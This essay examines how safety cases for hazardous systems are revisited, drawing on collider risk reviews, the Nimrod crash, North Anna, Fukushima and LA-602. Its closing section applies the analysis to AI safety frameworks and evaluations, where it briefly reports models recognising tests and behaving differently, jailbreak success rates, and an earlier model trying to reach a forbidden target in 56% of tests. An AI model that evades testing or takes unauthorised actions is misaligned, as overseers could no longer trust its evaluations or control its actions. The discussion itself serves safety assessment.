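The 1999 report dismissed the risk of black holes in a few lines. On a scale where 1 means that gravity is as strong as the nuclear force, Busza and colleagues put gravity's ordinary effects at RHIC at no more than 10^-22 and its quantum effects at about 10^-34. They called values even close to 1 "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. By the same formula, the LHC's full energy would raise the estimate for quantum effects only to about 10^-30.

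The calculation was correct, but it assumed that space has three dimensions. *The Black Hole Case*, by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, describes how Steven Giddings and other theorists worked out in 2001 what would happen if space had extra, hidden dimensions. Gravity could then be much stronger at very short distances than it appears in everyday life, and making a black hole would take much less energy. Giddings suggested that the LHC might make one every second.

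CERN commissioned a new study, published in 2003, which accepted that the LHC would produce black holes under the new theories but argued that they would evaporate almost at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes lose mass by giving off radiation, and that smaller ones lose it faster. Nobody has observed this radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped persuade physicists that it exists, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that the matter "remains an open question". Unruh later told a newspaper that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate, and in 2007 he called the effect "almost certainly right" despite its shaky derivation.

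Giddings then worked with Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, on an argument that would hold even if black holes never evaporated. They first calculated how fast a stable black hole would grow. It would be so much smaller than an atom that it would pass through solid rock and rarely hit anything. In a universe with seven dimensions, including time, it would need at least six billion years to consume the Earth, and the Sun will probably have engulfed the Earth by then. With five dimensions, the minimum fell to 300,000 years, which they did not consider long enough.

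Giddings and Mangano looked to cosmic rays for evidence of safety. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth or the Sun, while one made in the LHC might stay. Neutron stars are dense enough to stop a fast black hole, but their magnetic fields can slow incoming cosmic rays until the collisions are weaker than the LHC's. White dwarfs, the dense remains of ordinary stars, are less dense than neutron stars, and some also have strong magnetic fields. Giddings and Mangano found eight with suitable mass, age and magnetic field. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, those black holes should have destroyed the eight stars by now.

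The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga raised two objections within weeks. The first used a different model, in which black holes might grow quickly. Giddings and Mangano replied that he had applied the model inconsistently, and two physicists who had developed it later co-wrote a paper arguing that it implied no danger. The second objection was that Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes above a certain size, and that smaller ones might pass through a white dwarf. In 2009, Johnson found no answer to this second objection.

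### Whether the argument grew stronger

Johnson describes a pattern in which physicists gave a confident assurance, new theory undermined its premise, and they gave an equally confident assurance based on a different premise. The 1999 argument about black holes lasted two years and the 2003 argument lasted one. He concludes that a court should be slow to trust the third argument, because the theory it uses is still developing too fast. He doesn't claim that the LHC is dangerous or take a position on whether a judge should stop it.

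CERN's scientific policy committee saw the same events as progress. It wrote in 2008 that with the new work, "further layers of safety are added" to the earlier ones. On this view, criticism improved the safety case, as it should.

Johnson is right about the first change. Before 2001 the argument was that the LHC could not make black holes. That premise was lost, and the new argument, that the black holes would do no harm, replaced the old one instead of adding to it. The committee has the better case for the second change, since most physicists still expected black holes to evaporate and now had an argument for safety if they were wrong. Suppose the chance that black holes fail to evaporate is one in a thousand, and the chance that the white-dwarf argument is flawed is one in a hundred. If these were independent, the chance of both would be one in 100,000. They aren't fully independent,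 because both arguments require physicists to understand how the smallest possible black holes behave, and Plaga's unanswered objection was about those black holes.

The wording also became firmer as the argument passed up the organisation. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance". CERN's safety group, five theorists from its own staff, wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". The policy committee said that the evidence excluded any possibility of danger. It included the Sun in that evidence, though Giddings and Mangano had used white dwarfs because ordinary stars can't stop fast black holes. Anyone who read only the committee's summary would have misunderstood which observations the conclusion depended on.

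John Ellis, a member of the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG), told colleagues in August 2008 that within weeks of starting the LHC, "we will know that LSAG was right." But Giddings and Mangano calculated that a black hole could grow unnoticed for hundreds of thousands of years, so the Earth's survival since the LHC started is almost no evidence about slow-growing black holes.

### A liquid where physicists expected a gas

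RHIC was built partly to make a quark-gluon plasma, a state so hot that quarks are no longer confined inside protons and neutrons. In 1999 Busza and colleagues described it as a gas of quarks and gluons (the particles that bind quarks) moving almost freely. In 2005 RHIC's research teams announced that the matter they had made was a nearly perfect liquid, flowing with almost no internal friction. Phys.org's *What are the chances that a particle collider's strangelets will destroy the Earth?* (2014) gives its temperature as 4 trillion kelvin.

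The failed prediction concerned a property that wasn't a hazard, so the result wasn't an exceedance. By the shared-premise test, the failure mattered for safety only if any premise of the safety case also depended on the plasma being a gas.

Most of the safety arguments did not depend on whether the collisions produced a gas or a liquid. The cosmic-ray argument works whatever the collisions produce, as long as natural collisions produce the same thing. The unexpected liquid does raise the question of whether collisions between iron nuclei produce it as readily as collisions between gold nuclei, because the stronger limits from the Moon treat the two as equivalent. The argument that strangelets are cold objects that could not form in such heat applies to both a hot liquid and a hot gas.

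The premise most at risk concerned strangeness distillation, a hypothetical process in which a plasma rich in ordinary matter cools slowly by evaporating from its surface, loses its other quarks faster than its strange ones and ends up as a strangelet. Busza and colleagues dismissed it because they expected the plasma to contain little ordinary matter and to cool by expanding quickly. The unexpected finding that the plasma was a liquid probably helped the safety case on this point, although a liquid drop might sound more likely to evaporate from its surface. The evidence for the liquid was the way the matter rushed outwards together, which supports rapid expansion.

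Busza and colleagues admitted that physicists could not calculate reliably at the densities that matter for strange matter, and they relied on simpler models for qualitative guidance. The liquid was a reminder that such guidance can fail for strongly interacting quarks. This is a reason to trust the theoretical arguments less, but only somewhat, because several separate conclusions would have to be wrong at once for those arguments to fail.

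RHIC's data also replaced some theory with measurement. CERN's review (Ellis et al., 2008) used detailed counts of particles containing different numbers of strange quarks. The counts supported the argument that strangelets, if they exist, are less likely to form at the LHC than at RHIC. They could not show by themselves that RHIC was safe, because they only compared the two machines.

### More collisions at lower energy

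The trend that reassured CERN about raising collision energies was a reason for concern when Brookhaven lowered RHIC's. In a 2014 article for International Business Times, Johnson and another law professor, Michael Baram, called for a new risk review. The 1999 report had assumed that RHIC would run for ten years, but RHIC was entering its fifteenth. The next upgrade would allow it to produce collisions at 20 times the original design rate. The coming run would also include three weeks at 7.3 GeV per nucleon instead of 100, although the 1999 report had said that the most dangerous collisions were probably at much lower energies than RHIC's.

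Johnson and Baram also wanted different reviewers. They cited the judge Richard Posner, who had noted that the members of the 1999 committee either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or had a deep interest in the data. Congress had just created a commission to study the cost-effectiveness of the national laboratories, and Johnson and Baram proposed that it examine this risk too. Johnson told Phys.org that he couldn't say whether RHIC was too dangerous to run, but that the original assessment was out of date.

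Brookhaven National Laboratory does not appear to have replied to them directly. Its public page *Black Holes at RHIC?* calls the early concerns "unfounded" and refers readers to the 1999 committee, which doesn't answer a complaint about what had changed since 1999. The laboratory knew about the higher collision rate. Its article *A New Look for RHIC & Sharper View of QCD* quotes a manager telling RHIC's users in June 2014 that the collider was breaking records.

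The published formulas give a rough estimate. Twenty times as many collisions raise the supernova limit from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 2.5 million for each ten years of running. Lower energy reduces the limit, because weaker cosmic rays are much more common and so provide far more natural evidence. The formula that Busza and colleagues used for collisions in space gives about 7,000 times as many natural collisions at 7.3 GeV or above as at 100 GeV or above. The supernova limit for each low-energy collision should therefore be tighter by about the same factor. Gizmodo's *Could a juiced-up particle accelerator destroy the Earth?*, which reported the call for a review, also judged the risk exceptionally low.

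Johnson and Baram were right that the published safety case no longer described the machine, though a new review would probably have kept the old conclusion. Kent's objections to the supernova limit were also still open, because a larger number of natural collisions doesn't strengthen that limit if strangelets made in space are harmless for some other reason.

RHIC ended its programme in early 2026. Brookhaven plans to reuse part of the collider for a machine that collides electrons with nuclei, so the old counts of gold and iron collisions won't apply directly. CERN is studying a proton collider of around 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's design energy. A cosmic ray would need about 5 × 10^18 electronvolts to match it in a collision with a stationary proton, some 50 times what it needs to match the LHC. Such rays exist but are much rarer, so somebody would have to check that enough of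 them have struck the eight white dwarfs. In 1999, Busza and colleagues advised physicists to reconsider black holes and vacuum decay "each time a new facility opens up a new high energy frontier".

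## One-off, scheduled, triggered and continuous safety review

Busza and colleagues' advice raises the question of when people should re-examine the safety case for any hazardous system after approving it. In a one-off review, they assess the case once, usually before the system starts, and rely on it from then on. In a scheduled review, they reassess it on fixed dates, whatever has happened in between. In a triggered review, they must reassess it when a specified observation or change occurs. In a continuous review, they check the case's assumptions against incoming data for as long as the system is in use.

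An operator can use all four forms of review at once. At the chemical plant, a one-off review would be the engineers' analysis before the first batch. A scheduled review might be a full reassessment every January, and a triggered review would follow any reading above 55. Under continuous review, somebody would check, for every batch, the gas temperature, ingredient purity and steel thickness against the assumed values.

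### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during in-flight refuelling and touched a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of a government-commissioned investigation by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, strongly criticised the aircraft's safety case. BAE Systems, which had done most of the work on that case, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

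London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the Review as saying that work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the Review's summary, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many it had left that way. The fire hazard from the hot pipe was both open and unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's project team later rated it "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

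Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. He also concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This review failed mainly because it was done badly, so the Nimrod is weaker evidence against one-off reviews than it may appear.

But the aircraft's history also shows why even good work goes out of date. The original pipe dated from about 1969, and the manufacturer added another hot duct in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. All three contributed to the fire, but even a perfect review in 1970 could have covered only the original pipe. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, the duct added in 1979 ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

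Most people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, didn't know the safety case existed, so they couldn't compare it with the leaks and repairs they dealt with. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that military safety cases "languish on shelves" and often describe old aircraft as designed, without accounting for age and wear. He had recommended a single, concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, which front-line staff would help write and maintain throughout the aircraft's life. He intended the new name to stop people from assuming at the outset that an aircraft was safe.

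In December 2009 the ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), including a new approach to safety cases under the name "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues write that the ministry has since reviewed and rejected risk cases. The military aviation regulator's manual, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, still refers to safety cases and has a chapter on the mistakes made with the Nimrod's.

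### Ten-yearly reviews of reactors

Nuclear regulators in many countries require safety reviews at fixed intervals. The IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) recommends reviewing everything important to a plant's safety, typically every ten years. Reviewers compare the plant with current safety standards as well as those that applied when it was built. For an old plant, the comparison with current standards can be the most useful part, because a reactor may still meet its original standard after engineers have learned that the standard was too weak.

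A scheduled review doesn't depend on anybody noticing that something is wrong. Steel becomes brittle, experienced staff retire and towns grow nearer to the plant, and all of these can happen without setting off an alarm. A schedule also means that managers don't have to justify holding a full review in an ordinary year.

The weakness of periodic review is the time between reviews. If an assumption fails at a random moment in a ten-year cycle, the failure goes unexamined for five years on average, and for almost ten if it happens just after a review. EPRI's *Periodic Safety Reviews (PSRs)* cites IAEA guidance that these reviews complement routine and special reviews rather than replace them. Operators may also use a periodic review to support restarting a plant after a long shutdown.

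### North Anna after the earthquake

American rules require a special review of a nuclear reactor after a strong enough earthquake. The reactor must shut down if the ground shakes harder than in its "operating basis earthquake", a level that engineers set when they design the plant. This level is lower than the "design basis earthquake", which the plant's safety equipment must withstand. Before restarting, the operator must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the features needed for safe operation have suffered "no functional damage".

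On 23 August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck about 10 miles from the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia. Both reactors were at full power and shut down automatically, and the site lost its outside electricity supply. Four emergency diesel generators started, but one developed a coolant leak and staff had to shut it down. At a Nuclear Regulatory Commission meeting that October, the chairman said North Anna was the first operating American plant to experience an earthquake beyond its design basis.

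NRC (2011) told a member of Congress that the regulator and the operator had each suspected from partial data, soon after the earthquake, that the trigger had been passed. The operator confirmed it on 8 September, 16 days after the earthquake. The delay did no harm because both reactors were already off, but a trigger that takes two weeks to confirm would be of little use for a hazard that develops in hours.

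NRC's *North Anna Power Station Restart Action Plan* (2011) set conditions for restarting the plant after an earthquake. The operator's trained staff had to inspect the plant, NRC inspectors had to check their findings, and NRC engineers had to accept the operator's short-term analyses. The plan warned that damage might be hidden. Investigators also had to work out why the reactors had shut down, since the instruments had registered a sudden drop in nuclear power before the site lost its electricity. Evans (2012), in *Request for Licensee Comments on Proposed Director's Decision*, reports that the operator attributed the drop to the earthquake moving the core and the detectors, together with small changes in the reaction.

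Thomas Saporito, a member of the public, petitioned the NRC to suspend or revoke the plant's licences and fine the operator a million dollars, objecting that the inspections were incomplete. The NRC refused immediate action, partly because its rules already required the plant to stay shut until the operator had proved that it was undamaged. On 11 November, 80 days after the earthquake, the NRC concluded that the operator had proved this.

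The chief nuclear officer of Dominion, the operator, drew a broader conclusion, saying the lack of damage clearly demonstrated that the plant could withstand more than its design basis. Dominion had also said that the shaking exceeded the design basis only very briefly and at certain frequencies, and never exceeded a level that later analysis had shown the plant could withstand. NRC's *The North Anna Earthquake* (2012) also reports that safety equipment was undamaged. The inspections were good evidence that the plant had survived this earthquake intact, but weaker evidence about how it would fare in a longer one or one with more energy at other frequencies.

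The rule also let the operator restart once it had shown that the plant was undamaged, without explaining why the ground had moved more than the designers expected. The NRC put off deciding whether to update the plant's earthquake standard until after the restart. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO had to address both the plant's condition and the cause of the unexpected ground motion, and the first reactor took almost 22 months to restart. Whether 80 days was too short depends on how likely another strong earthquake was before the postponed work was finished, and that work would help to estimate the likelihood.

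### The tenfold limit on virus growth

In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, attached a much less effective condition to a grant for EcoHealth Alliance. This non-profit studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where researchers combined parts of different viruses to learn which could infect people. If a modified virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent, they had to stop the experiments and report it. EcoHealth had proposed the tenfold figure itself.

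The researchers later infected mice that carried a human receptor. In the first days, mice given some of the modified viruses had far more than ten times as much viral genetic material in their lungs as mice given the parent virus. By the end of the experiment the difference had disappeared. In October 2021 Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, wrote to Congress that mice infected with one modified virus had also become sicker, and that EcoHealth had not reported this immediately, although its grant required it to. He added that the viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

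EcoHealth disputed this, saying that it had reported the growth data in an April 2018 annual progress report and that NIH had raised no concern. It also denied that the result had reached the trigger level, arguing that the test counted genetic material, not live virus, and that the early difference had not lasted. In 2023 the health department's inspector general criticised NIH for inadequate monitoring and EcoHealth for failing to meet its reporting duties. In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

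The tenfold threshold was clear, but the condition left room to disagree about what to count, on which day of the infection, and whether in cells or in animals. A better condition might have read: "Stop if the lungs contain more than ten times as many copies of the viral genome on any day." EcoHealth also had to recognise for itself that its result required it to stop work. Even if its account of the 2018 report is correct, the condition still failed, because a trigger is useful only if the people who receive the report know they need to make a decision.

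### Indicators tied to a claim

UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, uses safety performance indicators to link measurements explicitly to claims in the safety case. Each indicator consists of a measurement, a threshold and the claim that the measurement tests. A measurement that crosses its threshold is evidence against the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

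Suppose a company claims that its cars recognise pedestrians in time to stop, and sets a threshold of one late recognition per 100,000 encounters. The measured rate across its fleet is three per 100,000. In every case the pedestrian stepped back or the car swerved, so the company has had no accidents. The claim is still false as written, and so is any larger claim that depends on it, such as "the car is safe in city centres". The company can improve the software, stop operating in city centres or find a different argument, but it can't answer the failed claim by pointing to its accident record.

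In a safety case, the engineers can trace the failed claim upwards and see which conclusions have lost their support. They are applying the shared-premise test, with the dependencies mapped in advance. An ordinary performance chart could contain the same number without showing which conclusions depend on it.

Indicators also produce evidence much faster than accidents do. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars are no worse. If its fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians a day, 30 days without a late recognition would support the claim about pedestrians with the same confidence. However, that month would provide no evidence about crashes with other causes, and somebody still has to test the assumed link between late recognitions and deaths.

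An indicator can only test a claim that somebody has written down. The company could get some warning of hazards nobody listed by counting how often its cars meet an object they can't classify. That count would not include objects the cars misclassify with confidence, such as an overturned lorry classified as open sky.

### The premises of continuous review

The case for continuous review depends on four premises: the assumptions behind safety cases sometimes fail while the system is in use, these failures become visible before they do harm, somebody can then act in time, and the benefits of the checks outweigh their drawbacks. If any premise is false for a particular system, the argument doesn't apply to it.

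There is good evidence that safety assumptions fail while systems are in use. The RAF began flying its Nimrods more intensively in the late 1990s, and the ministry kept extending their service life. RHIC ran longer and at a higher collision rate than its safety report had assumed. These examples come from systems that attracted critics or killed people, so they don't show how often assumptions fail. But systems that run for decades usually change, so a safety case becomes less accurate if nobody updates it.

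Some failures show signs before they do harm, depending on the hazard. The Nimrod fleet leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Challenger*'s O-rings eroded on earlier flights. Corrosion and wear usually leave signs too. But a coastal reactor runs normally until the tsunami hits, and data from its gauges won't show that the sea wall is too low. For hazards like this, continuous review has to include new research about the outside world as well as measurements from the plant.

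In 2002 a Japanese government panel said that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's east coast. In 2008 staff and contractors at TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, applied this to the plant and calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres above sea level. The plant's protection was designed for 5.7 metres, and four of its six reactors stood on ground 10 metres high. TEPCO's managers doubted the assumption behind the result and asked Japan's civil engineering society to study it. They still had not raised the protection when they gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of roughly 14 to 15 metres flooded the site.

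So someone had discovered the failed assumption almost three years before the harm. Whether TEPCO could have acted in time is disputed. Japan's Supreme Court held in 2022 that the government was not liable to people who had fled, because the real earthquake was much larger than the one in the calculation and a wall designed for the calculated wave would probably not have kept the water out. A month later, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen, partly because TEPCO could have made key buildings watertight in time. An appeal court overturned that order in 2025, finding that the executives had not had enough reason to expect such a tsunami.

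These rulings concern legal liability, which requires more than a good engineering reason to act. The engineering question is easier because, although a sea wall might have taken longer than three years, watertight doors and a spare generator on higher ground would not have depended on the exact size or direction of the wave. TEPCO had the information that continuous review is supposed to produce, but it lacked a rule like the one at North Anna, under which someone must act when a number exceeds a fixed level, and the plant stays shut until they have. Such a rule could have required temporary protection within six months of any credible estimate above the design height, while experts argued about the estimate.

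### What frequent checks cost

More frequent checks catch failed assumptions sooner but produce more false alarms. The table shows an invented system in which a failed assumption carries a 2% chance of serious harm per year until somebody corrects it. Each check finds any failed assumption but raises a false alarm 1% of the time.

| Time between checks | Average wait for the next check | Chance of harm during the wait | False alarms in ten years |
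|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 5 years | 9% | 0.01 |
| One year | 6 months | 1% | 0.1 |
| One month | 2 weeks | 0.08% | 1.2 |
| One day | 12 hours | 0.003% | 37 |

Suppose one assumption fails every ten years. Leaving aside the cost of the checks, moving from ten-yearly to yearly checks is worthwhile if the harm would cost slightly more than a single false alarm. Moving from monthly to daily checks is worthwhile only if the harm would cost about 44,000 times as much as a false alarm. A reactor accident might cost that much, but the harm from most machines wouldn't, and their operators would do better to spend the money on making each check more accurate.

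Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real change. Suppose the vessel runs one batch a day, its readings have a standard deviation of 3, and the alarm is set at 51. If the average pressure shifted from 40 to 48, the alarm would go off on only about one day in six. The engineers would notice within a week or so, which may be soon enough for corrosion but not for a runaway reaction.

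Even when only 5% of alarms are genuine, stopping for every alarm is worthwhile if stopping for a genuine one prevents more than 20 times as much harm as a stop causes. Taking a second measurement first can avoid some unnecessary stops, provided that the system can run safely during the measurement.

### Who may move a threshold

People will want to change any threshold that causes expensive stops, and sometimes they should. After an earthquake, for example, better data may show that a plant's trigger level was too low or too high. But a change is dangerous when people make it because a reading has just passed the threshold, using reasons they didn't have the day before. Operators can guard against this by recording in advance what the threshold protects, who may change it and what evidence a change requires. They can also apply the old threshold to the reading that prompted the change, so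 that the event is still reviewed.

The person authorised to change the threshold should not also be responsible for meeting the schedule. This is hard to arrange because the people who know a system best usually work for its operator. QinetiQ was nominally independent of both BAE and the ministry, yet nobody there read the reports. Haddon-Cave therefore wanted safety cases brought in-house and owned by the regulator. Maintainers and aircrew would contribute what they knew, but someone else would decide whether it was good enough.

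Frequent checks by a well-placed reviewer can also examine the wrong thing. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Checking every month that staff have filled in the forms may be called continuous review, but it would not have found the Nimrod's hot pipe. At North Anna, by contrast, the NRC had its own inspectors on site and could keep the plant shut, so its approval carried more weight than a consultant's signature.

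Government laboratories often have no outside reviewer of this kind. Johnson points out that American law largely leaves agencies to judge the risks of their own experiments. People can sue the government for injuries, but only for compensation afterwards, and not over decisions that agencies have discretion to make. He also notes that regulators of private companies often act on a one in a million chance of killing a single person, while the Department of Energy started RHIC after a report that included an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the chance of a danger to the whole planet. The actual risk could have been lower than that bound, so the contrast is less stark than it looks, but nobody outside the department had to agree that the bound was good enough.

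### Igniting the atmosphere

Reviewing safety after an activity has started only works if the first failure leaves someone to do the review. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, raised the possibility that the explosion would leave no one. It might become so hot that nitrogen nuclei in the air would fuse, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the idea to Hans Bethe, who later led the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe told an interviewer that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, and he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

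The fullest surviving version of the argument is a report called LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They wrote it in August 1946, a year after the first test, known as Trinity, so it may not match the earlier reasoning exactly. Its central idea is a comparison between the energy that hot air loses and the energy that fusion adds:

safety factor = energy lost / energy gained

The reaction can spread only if the safety factor is below 1. Otherwise, each newly heated region cools faster than fusion can heat it.

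To calculate the gain, the physicists needed to know the chance that two colliding nitrogen nuclei would react, which nobody had measured. They assumed that the nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy of one of the most productive reactions. Both assumptions exaggerate the danger. In a second version, they allowed for the electrical repulsion that keeps slower nuclei apart, which reduces the gain at lower temperatures.

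The main energy loss is radiation. Fusion products share their energy with electrons in the air, and the electrons give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes from the hot region. The physicists found that the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature they calculated. However, the safety factor fell as the temperature rose, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 near 10 MeV, or over 100 billion degrees. They called this "disquieting" in their abstract, which is quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

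The report then argues that no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. Energetic particles travel a long way before they stop, so a small hot region would lose them to the cold air outside, and the reaction would need a sphere nearly 60 metres in radius. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take more energy than the complete fission of a million kilograms of plutonium would release. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a further argument from the abstract. In a very large fireball, radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry away more of their energy, so the energy loss would increase as the reaction became large enough to be a concern.

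LA-602's safety factor of 1.6 seems small given that, eight years later, Castle Bravo's yield was two and a half times the same laboratory's best estimate. But Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, while LA-602 used assumptions that favoured ignition, so its true margin was probably much larger. The argument that a bomb couldn't heat enough air had a margin of more than 100,000 for Trinity. The remaining danger was that the analysis had missed a mechanism, as the Bravo estimate had missed lithium-7's contribution. LA-602 acknowledged that "some other less simple mode of burning" remained a distant possibility, and it called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

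In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, calculated that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere or the oceans under any circumstances. Their work was a useful check on LA-602, but it came 34 years after the Trinity test, so it could not inform the decision to go ahead.

When the first failure would be final, the safety case has to address beforehand the problems that later reviews would catch in other systems. LA-602 does some of this. It assumes the more dangerous case wherever there is uncertainty, states the safety margin and describes how the argument might be incomplete. It also gives two partly separate reasons for safety, since the claim that no bomb could heat enough air doesn't depend on how readily nitrogen reacts. Experimenters could have strengthened the case by firing nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen in an accelerator, where an unexpectedly strong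 reaction would have affected only a few atoms.

The bomb project most lacked a reviewer with no stake in the test. Bethe was a capable critic, but he was helping to build the bomb. LA-602 stayed secret until 1973, so outside physicists couldn't look for the missing mechanism. Johnson argues for advance legal limits on experiments that could cause harm nobody could reverse or compensate for, and he would let judges hear challenges to them. A wartime court could hardly have heard such a challenge without revealing the bomb, but the project could have given a few physicists who weren't building it the power to delay the test.

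They would also have needed to decide how small the risk had to be. A one-in-a-million chance of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive amounts to 2,300 expected deaths. LA-602 gives no probability, and multiplying its safety factors wouldn't produce one, because those factors don't measure the chance that the argument leaves something out.

Triggered review can still work for a final failure if the trigger is a change of plan, because the review then happens before anyone acts. The approval for Trinity could have covered only bombs up to a stated energy, with a new safety case required for a larger bomb or a test in different surroundings. In early 1946, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman asked whether an underwater test might ignite the sea, which an analysis of nitrogen in dry air could not settle. Under such a rule, the planners would have had to answer him before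 firing the bomb.

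## How AI safety claims are tested and revised

AI developers use a rule much like the one that could have been applied to the Trinity test. They set levels of ability in advance and require a new safety argument when a model reaches one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its 2025 version, sets two such levels, High and Critical. The company doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards while it is still in development, even if nobody plans to release it. The claim that a model is below one of these levels is a safety prediction, because it relies on a few weeks of tests to judge everything that people might later do with the model.

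### Arguing that a model can't do the harmful thing

In an inability argument, the developer claims that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. Barrett and colleagues, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, study a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. Its main claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it. The first is that in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, the system would not help attackers who use conventional methods. The second is that the system poses no risk of a novel kind of attack.

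Test results support AI safety claims only if, among other things, the tests draw out the model's full ability. A model that fails a task in an hour with no tools might complete it in a day with good ones. It might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now advises developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that block further work.

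Test results also have to carry over to real use. Suppose a model fails all 60 attempts at a harmful task. By the rule of three, testers can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 5% of the time. But if the rate were 5%, an attacker who tried 100 times would be over 99% likely to succeed at least once. To be equally confident that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of any success in 100 tries, testers would need to see about 6,000 failures in a row. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts won't help an attacker if the model can't do the task at all, but testers can't conclude that it can't from 60 failures.

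The third premise is that later changes add little to a model's ability. Users can connect a model to new software, give it more computing time or train it further. A developer can allow for this by setting the trigger level well below the level of ability that would do harm, as the plant's engineers set theirs at 55 for a vessel that holds 100. But the developer has to choose that margin by forecasting how much the changes will add, and forecasts of AI capability have a short and uneven record.

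If any of these premises is false, the tests will usually underestimate the model's abilities, though they can overestimate them if, for example, the model saw the answers during training. Errors in an inability argument therefore mostly make a model seem safer than it is, so an assessor should be more suspicious of a low score than of a high one.

### Arguments that depend on safeguards

Once a model is able to cause harm, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a control argument, that the developer prevents the harm, from a trustworthiness argument, that the system can be trusted not to cause it.

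OpenAI published *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, a model with strong cyber abilities. The company had to deal with the danger that malicious people might use the model for attacks and the danger that the model might take harmful actions nobody had authorised.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a malicious user who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore adds other layers of protection, including automatic classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts. If a second layer also missed 8.5% of attempts, and its misses were unrelated to the first layer's, only 0.7% would get past both. The true figure would probably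 be higher because attackers look for requests that defeat both layers at once.

OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by giving models a tempting target they were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the target in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that the two models behave differently in that situation. By the rule of three, though, only a very long run of tests without an attempt could show that Astra's rate is very low. OpenAI also modelled the tests on an incident it already knew about, and a model that recognised the trap would have left the target alone too. A trustworthiness argument therefore still depends on whether the tests show what the model would do elsewhere.

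### Recording doubts and adding up confidence

Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, to estimate how much confidence a safety case deserves. Assessors first check that the main claim follows logically from the claims that support it. They then estimate the probability that each basic claim is true and combine these estimates into a figure for the whole argument.

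They tried this on a fragment of the cyber template with seven components, all of which have to hold. For 95% confidence in the fragment, each component needed 99.3%. Raising 0.993 to the seventh power gives 0.952, and adding seven doubts of 0.7% gives a total doubt of 4.9%, so the two methods they used agree. If confidence in each component were 90%, which would be respectable for most expert judgements, confidence in the fragment would be only 48%.

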